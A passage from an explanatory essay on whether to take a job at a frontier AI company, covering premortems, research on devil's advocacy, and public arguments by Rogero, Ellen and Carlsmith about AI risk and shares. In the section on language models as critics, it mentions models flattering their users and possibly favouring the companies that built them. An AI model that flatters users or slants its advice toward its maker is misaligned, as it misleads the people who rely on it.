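So far, Ruth has explained at length how joining could go wrong but not how the nonprofit job could, which tilts the result towards declining. Suppose that merely imagining the failure lowers a person's confidence by 10 points, even if she discovers nothing. With a threshold of 67%, everyone whose honest estimate is between 67% and 77% would then decline a job that they should have accepted by their own standards, and nobody would be pushed towards accepting.

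*The Power of Pre-mortems*, from Klein's company ShadowBox Training, lists a "Double-Barreled" approach for balancing risk against inaction among his adaptations of the method. Other versions consider success as well as failure. In one that Farnam Street describes, one group explains why a project was a disaster, another explains why it was a triumph, and the team uses both sets of reasons to strengthen the plan. The 80,000 Hours pre-party is a similar exercise for one person. But imagining that joining went wonderfully would not show Ruth what was wrong with the nonprofit job. To see that, she has to suppose that she took the nonprofit job and that this was the mistake.

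She writes: "It is January 2029. I took the nonprofit job, and the world is worse off than if I had joined the company. Why?" Her reasons include these:

- The nonprofit had another candidate who would have done the work nearly as well.
- It ran out of money in the spring of 2028. ("I never asked how long its funding would last.")
- Companies gave it a few days with each new model, so its tests found little.
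- The engineer who took the training post instead of me never questioned anything.
- Nobody in government wanted my advice, because I had never worked where the models are built.

The last of these has some support. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-wrote the influential *AI 2027* report. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions both to show the influence frontier employees can have, and says there are dozens of examples. It doesn't say how many people joined with the same hopes and had no such influence, so Ruth can't estimate her own chances from it.

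She sorts the reasons as before. She can ask the nonprofit about its funding and access to models before she decides. If she goes there, she can set conditions for leaving that job too. For example, she will apply elsewhere if, by January 2028, the nonprofit has not tested an important model before its release.

The nonprofit replies that its money will last until 2030 and that it has a second candidate whom it likes almost as much as Ruth, so she would add less there than she had thought. She measures B and H against the nonprofit job, so both change. If the job is worth 2 points less than she believed, B rises from 10 to 12, H falls from 20 to 18, and the threshold drops to 18/30, or 60%, which her 65% now exceeds. If the nonprofit had said it would otherwise leave the post empty, the job might have been worth 2 points more, and the threshold would have risen to 22/30, or 73%.

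A one-sided premortem would have missed this, because none of her reasons for regretting the company job would have led her to ask the nonprofit about other candidates. But the difference between 65% and 60% is small for such rough estimates. Ruth could spend another week refining them, or she could look for a better option. According to *How to make career decisions*, considering too few options is the most dangerous bias in decisions of this kind, and people who ask whether they should do A or B often end up preferring something else.

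She asks the company again for a place on the safety team, now that it wants her signature. If it agrees, she no longer needs to move there later, and her confidence that joining is right rises to about 90%, above every threshold in the table. If it refuses, she should doubt that it will be more willing in eighteen months. If she then cut her estimated chance of getting the move from three in eight to one in five, she would be 58% sure that joining was right, and she would take the nonprofit job.

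### When to do it

The best time for a premortem is after the last interview and before accepting the offer. Ruth then knows the plan well enough to criticise it, and the company still has a reason to answer her questions. McDermott says a team can finish a premortem in under thirty minutes. Replies to her emails take longer, so someone who starts the night before the deadline won't have time to check the worries they list. 80,000 Hours advises letting several days pass after a first assessment, which also gives the mood of the exercise time to wear off.

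An employee has a second good opportunity for a premortem some months before her first shares vest, or become hers to keep. According to 80,000 Hours, pay at these companies often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years. A premortem in the final fortnight would be of little use, since almost anyone would wait two weeks for a large sum. Three or four months ahead, the wait is long enough to matter, and she can ask whether she would stay if the shares were already hers. If not, she should recognise that she is staying for the money, though she may still decide that this is a good reason, particularly if she plans to give a lot of it away.

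A change of role calls for a new premortem because the old one was about a different job. Ruth's list, for instance, would barely cover managing the training team. 80,000 Hours tells employees to notice when a change means their work no longer has the effect they wanted, which is harder if the change comes with a promotion or happens gradually.

Between these occasions Ruth can reread her list. 80,000 Hours suggests reviewing a career plan every 6 to 24 months, but the NWS handout's interval of three or four months seems better for this kind of job, because a company can change its safety policy, leading model and safety team structure in less than two years. Rereading the list takes five minutes, and she only needs to repeat the whole exercise if something on it has happened.

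### How it goes wrong

Miller and Rosenblum are enthusiastic about premortems. Miller led an outside team that reviewed plans for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, and he reports that the team always learned something new in a couple of dozen reviews. This is a low bar, since a team could learn something new from a premortem on a good plan. Miller and Rosenblum also did a quick premortem on the premortem itself and found three ways it might backfire in government.

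Opponents of a plan could use the results of a premortem against it, for example by telling the secretary of defence that they had found a dozen major problems in an hour. If Ruth shows her list to a friend who already disapproves of the company, he may count the reasons and think the matter settled, although any job would produce a list. A recruiter could use her reasons for regretting the nonprofit in the same way.

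A premortem can also leak, so Miller and Rosenblum worked quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. Collins, by contrast, recommends documenting every risk and returning to the list throughout a project. A candidate should follow Collins's advice, because nobody can hold her to a condition for leaving that she never wrote down. Once she is an employee, though, it would be awkward to have a page on her work laptop about how her employer might do harm. She can keep it on paper at home and leave out anything confidential.

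A premortem can also lead people to water the plan down, or to drag out the process trying in vain to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum write that a very low-risk plan "may also have little or no upside". A candidate who rejects every job with a plausible story of harm will end up in one that makes no difference, when they could have done more good elsewhere.

In finance, the problem seems to be that people treat premortems as a formality. Klein wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street* with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, who have both worked as investors and taught finance. *Problems with Premortems* lists it as an unpublished manuscript from 2019. The three discussed it on an investment podcast, and Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis* describes it as a detailed look at how to run a premortem properly. Because the paper is unpublished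 and co-written by the method's inventor, it is weak evidence of how common the misuse is. But investors are in a similar position to a job candidate, because by the time they run a premortem they have often put weeks into a deal and want it to go through.

John Huston, who manages a group of investment funds in Ohio, told the Journal of Accountancy that premortems had led his team to consider risks it normally wouldn't have, and had added "an extra level of certainty" to its decisions. Both could be true if the team became more certain about the good investments and dropped some of the others. If it became more certain every time, the premortem was probably just a routine step before saying yes. Ruth would be treating her premortem the same way if she counted her contract as dealt with before the lawyer had read it. If he finds a clause that would stop her from warning anybody, she still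 has to get the company to remove it.

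## Does it help to invite critics to argue against joining?

Ruth's five reasons for regretting the company job share an assumption that she did not notice. She counted missing the move to the safety team as a failure, so she took it for granted that the team was a good place to end up. Plenty of people dispute that. If she had shown one of them her page, he would have gone straight to the 90% she gave herself for the case in which she gets the move. Suppose he talked her down to 60%. With the three-in-eight chance of moving that she worked out from the company's answer, she would be this sure that joining was right:

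0.375 × 60% + 0.625 × 50% = 54%

That is 11 points lower than the premortem left her, and below the 60% she needed after the nonprofit answered her questions.

A critic may know things that Ruth doesn't, as the man with the laptops did on Klein's air-campaign project. A former member of the training team could tell her why five of the eight people who asked to move never did. But she didn't lack information about the safety team, since the case against such teams is public. She had a motive not to think of that case, because if it is right, both halves of her plan are bad.

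### Critics who are assigned the part

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue a position they may not hold. The Catholic Church created the office in 1587 so that someone would argue against each candidate for sainthood. Management researchers later compared using a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. A devil's advocate would tell Ruth what is wrong with the company job, and someone using dialectical inquiry would also argue for the nonprofit.

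In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees. The groups with built-in conflict made better strategic decisions. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989), Schweiger and Sandberg found that groups using either kind of conflict produced better recommendations than their own members did on average, while consensus groups did not. So the conflict seems to help by drawing out what people already know. But a group can beat its average member without matching its best one, and a candidate with one well-informed friend might do as well just by asking that friend.

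Fjermestad's 2019 review of 52 studies found that experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The case and field results may reflect a tendency for organisations to be pleased with an elaborate procedure after putting effort into it. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995) found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or relying on an expert's proposal. Groups that met by computer considered more alternatives and were happier with the process than groups that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. Ruth is deciding alone, so she loses little by arguing with a critic in writing.

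Most of this research concerns groups, but some of it studies individuals. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, subjects received the critique on paper or videotape, rather than from a critic in person, before recommending a strategy for a company.

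In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers. The conflict groups again made better decisions, but their members accepted those decisions less readily. A company needs acceptance because its managers have to carry out the plan. Ruth would carry out her own decision, but she might start the job with less enthusiasm after hearing the best case against it.

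All these people were also working on somebody else's business problem, and the researchers could grade their answers, whereas Ruth wants the job and nobody can grade hers.

### Critics who mean it

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted for years that a critic playing a part could have the same effect as an authentic dissenter, who believes the opposing case. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes how she tested this.

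In her first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, rising in steps of $75,000. The researchers had picked a case in which everyone favoured a low sum, and had written all the messages each participant received. Two of the other members always seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His words were identical whether he was sincere or playing devil's advocate.

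Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a believer listed more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. Nemeth thinks they were convincing themselves that they had been right.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether it matters what the devil's advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then suggested as many solutions as possible. Some knew that the advocate privately agreed with them, some knew that she believed what she was arguing, and some didn't know her view. What they knew about her view made no difference. Only people who faced an authentic dissenter came up with more solutions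 and more creative ones.

The advocate who believed her own argument differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue it. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind. If so, Ruth gains little by asking a friend to "be the critic for an hour", even if he agrees with the critics.

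This does not contradict the management research, in which having a devil's advocate worked better than having no critic. Those advocates usually study a particular proposal and work out their own objections, which may include a real fault. Nemeth's advocates typed from a script, so participants could only react to how sincere they seemed. She also measured participants' thoughts and solutions. Thinking of more solutions to a management problem is probably useful, but it isn't the same as making the right decision.

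Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied how people choose what to find out next, which is closer to what a candidate does between getting an offer and answering it. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone already favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Half of the groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they favoured, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Differences in confidence largely explained the effect, presumably because people became less sure of themselves when they found that a colleague disagreed.

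A candidate whose friends all think she should join, or all think she should refuse, is in a similar position to the study's unanimous groups. The study had only 67 groups, split four ways, which is too few to measure precisely how much one dissenting friend would help. But its participants were employees and managers, who are more like her than undergraduates are.

Someone who has already joined has to decide repeatedly whether to stay. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied repeated decisions of this kind in groups of three, which divided money between two alternatives and could persist with a losing one. Groups persisted less when they had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate. That suggests using both, although giving up on a losing course sooner helps only if it would have kept losing.

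In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth recommends that people who can't find a real critic spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about them. She calls this about as close as one can get to a real dissenter, though that is her opinion, not a result of her experiments. It also takes much longer than the thirty minutes Ruth spent on her premortem.

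### A critic who always says no

Joe Rogero, who thinks frontier AI research is likely to lead to human extinction, has made one of the clearest cases against joining. Several software engineers had asked him whether they should work at a frontier AI company, and in 2025 he wrote that his answer was always "No". His main argument goes like this:

1. The main thing these companies produce is research that makes AI more capable and brings superhuman machines closer.
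2. None of them is on track to make such machines safe.
3. Until somebody can, faster progress brings extinction closer.
4. Most safety work inside the companies helps them to keep going, or excuses it, without solving the hard problems.
5. One more safety researcher won't improve the odds by enough to change this.

The first three premises count against the training job. Ruth already half accepts them, which is why she wants to leave that team. Her plan depends on the fourth and fifth being false.

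For the fourth, Rogero, like 80,000 Hours, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he adds that companies can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets. He credits the companies with some landmark safety research and, all else equal, would like more of it. But he objects that they spend far more on capabilities and will use any safety result that helps with those.

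He also disputes the reason Ruth gave for her 90%, that building models would make her better at testing them. He thinks anyone these companies would hire for research is probably already good enough to do useful research elsewhere, and that the companies offer little mentoring anyway. Ruth could check this by asking the nonprofit whether it would prefer her now or after two years at the company.

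Rogero's case against joining in order to raise the alarm has held up less well. He argued that companies keep sensitive information for senior staff, that a person can blow the whistle only once, and that the public might not recognise the evidence as damning. He was right about the second point. But Coxon, a recent hire at Anthropic, revealed no secret when he resigned, and his warning reached a huge audience.

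Rogero judges a company by whether it would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop. In 2025 he thought every major company failed this test. The best evidence against his view is OpenAI's pause and cancelled release in 2026, but a pause is not the same as stopping until somebody understands the problem.

His answer is the same for everybody, so it can't depend on the details of Ruth's offer. She should ask him, or someone who agrees with him, which facts about a job would change his mind. If there are none, nothing she learns about the team matters to his argument, and she should spend her time examining its premises.

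### The numbers behind the disagreement

One commenter accused Rogero of selective fatalism. If there is even a 20% chance that the companies will make superhuman AI safe, he wrote, then a person who raises it to 20.01% has done something extraordinary. The argument is attractive because the stakes are so high. With eight billion people alive, an increase of 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average.

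But another commenter showed that the stakes are equally high on the other side. He supposed that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem themselves. A person who joined the company might speed it up and leave them less time. If that lowered their chance by 0.0025 points, he said, it would cancel out her contribution.

He didn't explain the figure, but it follows if it is enough for either side to succeed and if the two chances are independent. Call the company's chance a and the outsiders' chance b. The chance that somebody succeeds is

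a + (1 − a) × b

which is 84% here. Raising the company's chance only matters if the outsiders fail, which happens 20% of the time. Lowering the outsiders' chance only matters if the company fails, which happens 80% of the time. So the loss that cancels a gain of 0.01 points is

0.01 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.0025 points

The two commenters argued about the 20%, but it hardly affects this result. If the company's chance were 1%, the loss would be 0.0020 points instead. The outsiders' chance matters much more. To turn the loss into time, suppose that every year of warning the outsiders lose costs them a twentieth of their chance:

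| Outsiders' chance, given enough time | Loss that cancels a 0.01-point gain | Speed-up that causes this loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.0025 points | 5.5 hours |
| 50% | 0.0063 points | 22 hours |
| 20% | 0.0100 points | 3.7 days |
| 1% | 0.0124 points | 90 days |

Ruth's share of her training team's speed-up was a little over a day. If she also added 0.01 points to the company's chance, she would do net harm in the first two rows and net good in the last two. A safety researcher would presumably speed things up less, but still somewhat if Rogero is right that companies turn safety research into products.

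The commenter who defended joining thought nobody could realistically believe the probabilities that make joining harmful. He expected successful safety research to look like ordinary work on large models, and he expected purely theoretical approaches to fail. Those views put him near the bottom of the table. His opponent, who suspected that companies only pretend to work on the problem, is near the top. They agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

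Ruth's view on it probably matters more than anything she could learn about the training team. The gain of 0.01 points is also a guess, and someone who thinks the company's chance is close to zero has good reason to doubt that one person could raise it at all.

A different commenter argued that outside research helps only if somebody inside the companies understands and applies it, a point the table leaves out. Rogero answered that if outsiders produced a flawless manual, the engineers who build the models could follow it, though some companies would cut corners. He may be right about a manual, but most safety research is less finished than that, and the people applying it would need to know what it is for.

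The commenters also argued about motives. Rogero's ally said it is convenient to believe ordinary AI research will solve the problem, because then people can take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. His opponent replied that he had heard the same suspicion about theorists, who get pleasant nonprofit jobs and avoid a competitive field. A candidate can apply these suspicions to herself, but they don't help her decide which side is right.

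### Ellen's case against safety jobs

Rogero advises against all jobs at these companies. Remmelt Ellen criticizes the jobs with the best reputation. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), he argues, for four reasons, that a safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm on average.

He thinks that general methods for containing AI systems can't catch up while other engineers make the systems more complex and connect them to more of the world. Like Rogero, he says safety techniques help companies build and sell products, and he adds that findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for creating them. Competition also changes the job, since managers can order an employee to do work she never agreed to do and dismiss her if she refuses. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and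 reassure customers.

His evidence is uneven. He says he heard indirectly that Google managers were making safety researchers spend some of their hours on its Gemini model, but he can't confirm it. He also describes a safety researcher who offered to read his long outline on controlling AI and never did. He takes this as a sign of overwork, but people in every profession fail to read long outlines. His point about orders is stronger because taking orders is part of being employed, and Ruth has partly addressed it with her condition that she would leave if given a role she had not agreed to.

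80,000 Hours, whose job board lists jobs at these companies, replied under the post. It disagreed that safety research there does net harm, and said that even jobs outside safety can be the best career step for some readers. It referred Ellen to its published advice for its reasons. Ellen objected that people click straight through from the job board to the application without reading that advice, and asked 80,000 Hours to put a link beside each listing to its section on reducing the downsides. By then 80,000 Hours had removed one of the listings he had complained about.

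So the exchange became an argument about what 80,000 Hours should tell applicants, and nobody directly answered Ellen's first reason. A candidate who watches other people debate runs the same risk, so if she wants to know whether safety research can keep pace with larger models, she has to ask a safety researcher herself.

Another commenter answered Ellen with a replaceability argument based on people's beliefs, not their skill. He said that if Ruth refuses the job, someone less worried about AI will take it, and opinion at the company will move a little further from hers. He thought even a capabilities job might do good, because colleagues find it easier to dismiss warnings from a safety team than from an engineer. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, fits that idea.

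Ellen answered that people shouldn't consider the choice one by one. If Ruth alone refuses, the company hires the runner-up and loses very little. If a hundred people refuse because advisers have stopped recommending these jobs, the company has to go a hundred places further down its list, and everybody else notices. Both arguments can be right, since Ellen's is about what to advise a hundred people and the commenter's is about the effect of one person's choice. Ruth is deciding only for herself, unless she plans to refuse publicly or persuade others.

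### How to run it

A candidate could combine the experiments with these arguments in five steps:

| Step | Evidence that it helps |
| --- | --- |
| Choose critics who believe their case | Direct, but from groups working on set problems |
| Give them the written plan and its figures | Indirect, from advocates who criticised a specific proposal |
| State the critic's argument until he accepts it as his own | None in these experiments |
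| Let somebody else judge the replies | Indirect, from studies in which people couldn't see their own bias |
| Invite a critic of declining as well | Indirect, from studies of people who explained both outcomes |

A sincere critic may raise objections that are irrelevant to the decision. When the Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. According to Spirituality & Health, one of his objections was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church listened but decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still improved its scrutiny of the evidence. Ruth would do better with critics whose objections would count by her own standards, so she might choose one person who shares Rogero's view and another who has left the team she would join.

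She should send each critic her figures and ask which one is wrong and by how much. A reply like "your 90% should be 60%" is more useful than "you are being naive" because she then knows which estimate to recheck. She should also expect more than one round. The dissenters in Nemeth and colleagues' experiment kept up their case for eight rounds, and Nemeth thinks persistence is part of what makes dissent work.

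Before answering, Ruth writes out the critic's argument and asks whether she has it right. Her first attempt might be "you think the safety team is useless". The critic would correct her, because he thinks the team does good work and the company uses that work to release its next model sooner. Her best reply to the first version was a list of the team's publications, which does not answer his actual argument. Nobody in these experiments restated an argument this way, but the step takes ten minutes and would catch mistakes like this one.

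Joan, the friend who checks Ruth's leave conditions, can judge the replies by reading each objection beside Ruth's reply and marking whether Ruth answered it, conceded it or changed the subject. She doesn't have to decide who is right about AI. Because she is reading on paper, the critic's charm and confidence affect her less than they affect Ruth. A good debater could move Ruth's figures ten points towards either decision, so Ruth should change a figure only for a reason she would have accepted from a dull speaker.

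The person who argues against declining also has to believe the argument. A recruiter may well believe it, but the company pays him to hire Ruth. Somebody on the safety team who has no say in her application would be better, especially if he thinks the nonprofit can't do useful tests without more access to the models. Hoch's finding about order applies here too, so Ruth could toss a coin to decide which critic she hears first. She hears this critic in addition to doing her own premortem on declining, since he may know something about the nonprofit that she never thought to ask about.

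### Language models as critics

A candidate can also ask a language model for the case against joining. It will produce a competent one within a minute, and she doesn't risk straining a friendship. But the model is then a devil's advocate, because she assigned it the position. If people respond to it as Nemeth's participants responded to a devil's advocate, she may come away with more arguments for the view she already held.

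She could ask the model what it thinks without giving it a side. People disagree about whether a model holds opinions the way a critic does, and models also tend to agree with their users. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. If she opens her prompt with "I'm excited about this offer", she will probably get a kinder answer than if she opens with her doubts.

Consulting a model is even more awkward if the prospective employer made it, because the company's staff chose how it was trained, including how it talks about the company. That could bias its answers towards joining, or against joining if a company anxious to seem fair trained its model to be unusually critical of the company.

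Ruth can check for this roughly. She gives the model her plan and asks how serious the objections are on a scale from 0 to 10, then repeats the request with a rival's name in place of the employer's, and again with an invented name. She runs each version ten times, starting a new conversation each time, because the answers vary. If the average is 5 for the employer and 7 for the invented company, the name alone has changed the result by two points. Some of that difference might come from accurate information the model has about the employer, which may really be safer than an unknown company. Repeating the test with another developer's model would help her tell whether the difference reflects knowledge or bias, though a rival's model may be biased too.

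The score is only useful for this comparison. The GPT model that looked for bugs became more critical without becoming a better judge, so a low opinion of Ruth's plan could be very weak evidence against it.

A model is more useful for preparation. Ruth can ask it to explain Rogero's argument and to check whether her restatement misses anything before she sends it to the critic. She should leave out confidential details from her interviews. If the model belongs to the employer, she may prefer to discuss her doubts about the company with a different one.

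## How have people tested this decision in public?

Ruth argued over her decision in private, with a friend and a couple of critics. A few people have instead published their reasons for joining a frontier AI company and let strangers criticize them. Two of them wrote enough to compare with her procedure, though neither ran a premortem. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai, an AI safety researcher about to start on a company's safety team, published the arguments he had collected.

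### Carlsmith's objections to his own move

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gave his reasons for the move three days after his last day at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He had spent almost seven years there and led a team studying the risks of advanced AI. His new job was to help write the constitution that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI system, should behave.

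Carlsmith begins with the objection that this particular job won't do much good, because better instructions won't help much if most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey them. He partly accepts this. But he thinks an obedient system could also cause a catastrophe, much as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he asked for. He also thinks the document may affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power, and that the work suits his background.

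Then he takes up the general objections to people like him working at AI companies:

| Objection | His answer | What he concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic does more harm than good. | It probably does more good, and he could do good there even if it didn't. | He is less sure of this than he would like. |
| People should work to restrain AI development, and do it from outside. | Restraint buys time for safety research, so somebody has to do the research. Companies can also support restraint, for instance by sharing evidence of danger. | Companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. |
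| Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. | This particular job is much better for him there than anywhere else. | He is making the problem worse. |
| He won't be able to speak freely. | He agreed rules about his writing before he started. | Colleagues may put informal pressure on him. |
| The company will distort his views. | He has already published his main views, and he will stay in touch with people who disagree and keep his finances such that he can leave. | Some risk remains, and he won't promise not to change his mind. |
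| By joining, he endorses the company. | He has written down what he does and doesn't endorse. | He does think better of Anthropic than of some competitors. |

His answer about harm relies partly on a thought experiment. When he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. But he admits in a footnote that this could mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and some of them would presumably be doing safety research elsewhere.

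He can remain unsure here because he doesn't think the answer determines whether he should join. He knows people who do good inside organisations he considers more harmful than Anthropic. He calls this view an intuition, and a critic like Rogero would challenge it first.

### Why a double-digit risk didn't stop him

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that, and that nobody has an adequate plan to prevent it. In his view, no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and the medical and economic benefits don't justify it. He also thinks a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to do what Anthropic is trying to do.

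He gets from there to accepting the job in roughly four steps:

1. The only good excuse for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more able than people) is that somebody else would otherwise build it anyway.
2. No global agreement currently prevents that, and some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever their rivals do.
3. So Anthropic closing down on its own would not remove the danger, and might make things worse.
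4. What matters for his own choice is therefore the difference he would make, and he thinks he might make more of a difference at Anthropic than elsewhere.

Suppose the risk is 20% if he stays away and 19.99% if he joins. Joining then lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, the same difference he would make by cutting a 2% risk to 1.99%. On this reasoning, a large risk is not a reason to stay away, because it exists whether or not he joins. It would be a reason only if his work might raise the risk, or if taking part is wrong whatever difference he makes.

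Coxon started from nearly the same beliefs and resigned. According to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to build the technology themselves. This is close to Carlsmith's first two steps. Coxon objects that trying to make AI safe in a hurry "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Carlsmith lacks that confidence. He thinks only that Anthropic might be the best place for him, and that this is plausible enough to be worth trying.

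Coxon and Carlsmith disagree mainly about who has to prove their case. Coxon thinks uncertainty should stop a company from racing, while Carlsmith thinks it leaves a person free to join and find out. Their jobs may explain part of this, since Coxon worked on capabilities and Carlsmith went to write instructions for the models. Each could be right about his own job. Hubinger, who also stayed, agreed with Coxon that Anthropic has no plan for making superintelligence safe, though he considers the risk from present models low.

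### What would make him leave

Carlsmith negotiated the rules on his public writing before he started. Anthropic has to approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write what he likes on other subjects, including AI in general, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps Anthropic's communications staff informally updated. Ruth classed this kind of problem as one she could fix before signing, and Carlsmith did fix much of it. But Anthropic still has a say over what he writes about the constitution, which he will soon know better than almost any outsider.

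He then comes close to stating a condition for leaving. He hopes to keep doing roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants to do, given his other priorities. If he comes to feel that he can't do this at Anthropic, he will "view this as a strong reason to leave".

Outsiders can count his essays, so this is easier to check than "if the company becomes reckless". But he set no number and no date, he is the only judge, and a strong reason doesn't oblige him to do anything. He could also use the phrase about his other priorities to explain away almost any drop in output. A stricter version might commit him to resigning if he publishes fewer than three essays on the risks of AI in any twelve months, or if Anthropic stops him from publishing one. He might reasonably reject that, since he could have good reasons to publish little in a given year.

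His only other commitment is more general. If he concludes that working at Anthropic is a mistake, he aspires "to simply admit that I messed up, and to leave". He doesn't say what would lead him to that conclusion. He thinks he is more likely to leave for better work elsewhere.

In March 2026, about four months into the job, he told an audience at Yale Law School that he had helped write Claude's constitution. Anthropic had just removed its pledge to halt development. He had already warned in his essay that competition could lead companies to revise such policies, so the removal may not have surprised him. He had not committed in writing to reconsider his decision if it happened.

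### The argument about his shares

Adam, a reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic. Adam argued that, as a basic precaution, someone who helps judge whether an AI system is safe should not stand to lose a huge sum if it is judged unsafe.

An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied first. He had pledged half of them to charity and said he had never noticed his shares affecting him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought his friends, his colleagues and even living in Berkeley or San Francisco distorted his judgement far more. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that this was a risk. Some evidence supports the objection, since the entrepreneurs in Boyle and colleagues' study were almost unable to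 judge their own bias.

Giving shares away doesn't remove the incentive either. According to one account in the thread, Anthropic gives relatively early employees three dollars for every dollar's worth of shares they donate, on up to half of their holding. Later employees get one dollar, on up to a quarter. Suppose two employees each hold $1 million in shares and donate as much as the company will match. If the share price then halves, and the match falls with it, they lose this much:

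| | Early employee | Later employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares donated | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Charities receive, with the match | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Charities lose if the price halves | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Employee loses on the shares she kept | $250,000 | $375,000 |

The early employee has less of her own money at stake but a much larger altruistic reason to want the company to succeed. That may be a better motive, but it could bias her judgement of a risky release just as much. The employee who replied to Adam accepted this and said he would have nearly the same altruistic incentive without any shares, because his colleagues would give to similar causes.

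In his own reply, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and greatest for the company's leaders. He said refusing the shares would go a long way towards removing it, and would let outsiders see that he had done so. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also mentioned security, the freedom to fund his own projects, helping his family, and perhaps having children. He said he gave weight to both altruistic and personal reasons.

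He was also unsure what general rule to support. If companies paid all their staff in cash, nobody would have this conflict. But if only safety staff gave up their shares, with no extra cash in return, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and researchers who care about both money and safety might choose capabilities.

He decided to accept the shares for now, keep thinking, and talk to colleagues and friends. He may give the shares up if his view changes or his influence at the company grows. He set no date for reconsidering, which will probably get harder as more of the shares become his and he gets used to having them. His advisers will increasingly be colleagues who made the same choice.

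Readers also disagreed about whether giving up shares makes a person more convincing. One argued that inside the company, a warning might carry more weight if it came from somebody who would lose money by being right. He thought it was better to have no stake when addressing the public, because many people believe AI companies talk about extinction to drum up business. Coxon's case supports the second point. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios after leaving without his shares. Carlsmith can't say that if he later defends one of the company's decisions, though keeping the shares would make it costly for him to criticise one.

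### What his critics changed

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn wrote that Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, although Carlsmith had concluded the opposite. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently.

Colbourn's argument was stronger when he suggested that Carlsmith could do a great deal of good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty on AI. Carlsmith had said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but that he would not explain his thinking on that publicly. He may have had good reasons, such as other people's confidential offers, but readers could not check the comparison that mattered most, though they could check nearly everything else.

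In a popular comment, Michael Dickens asked under what conditions Anthropic should drop out of the race, because Carlsmith had written in his essay that such a time might come but had named no conditions. Another reader quoted Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, answering a similar question. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would consider whether stopping would persuade anyone else to stop. An employee couldn't easily turn that second test into a condition for leaving, because she would have to guess how the rest of the world would react.

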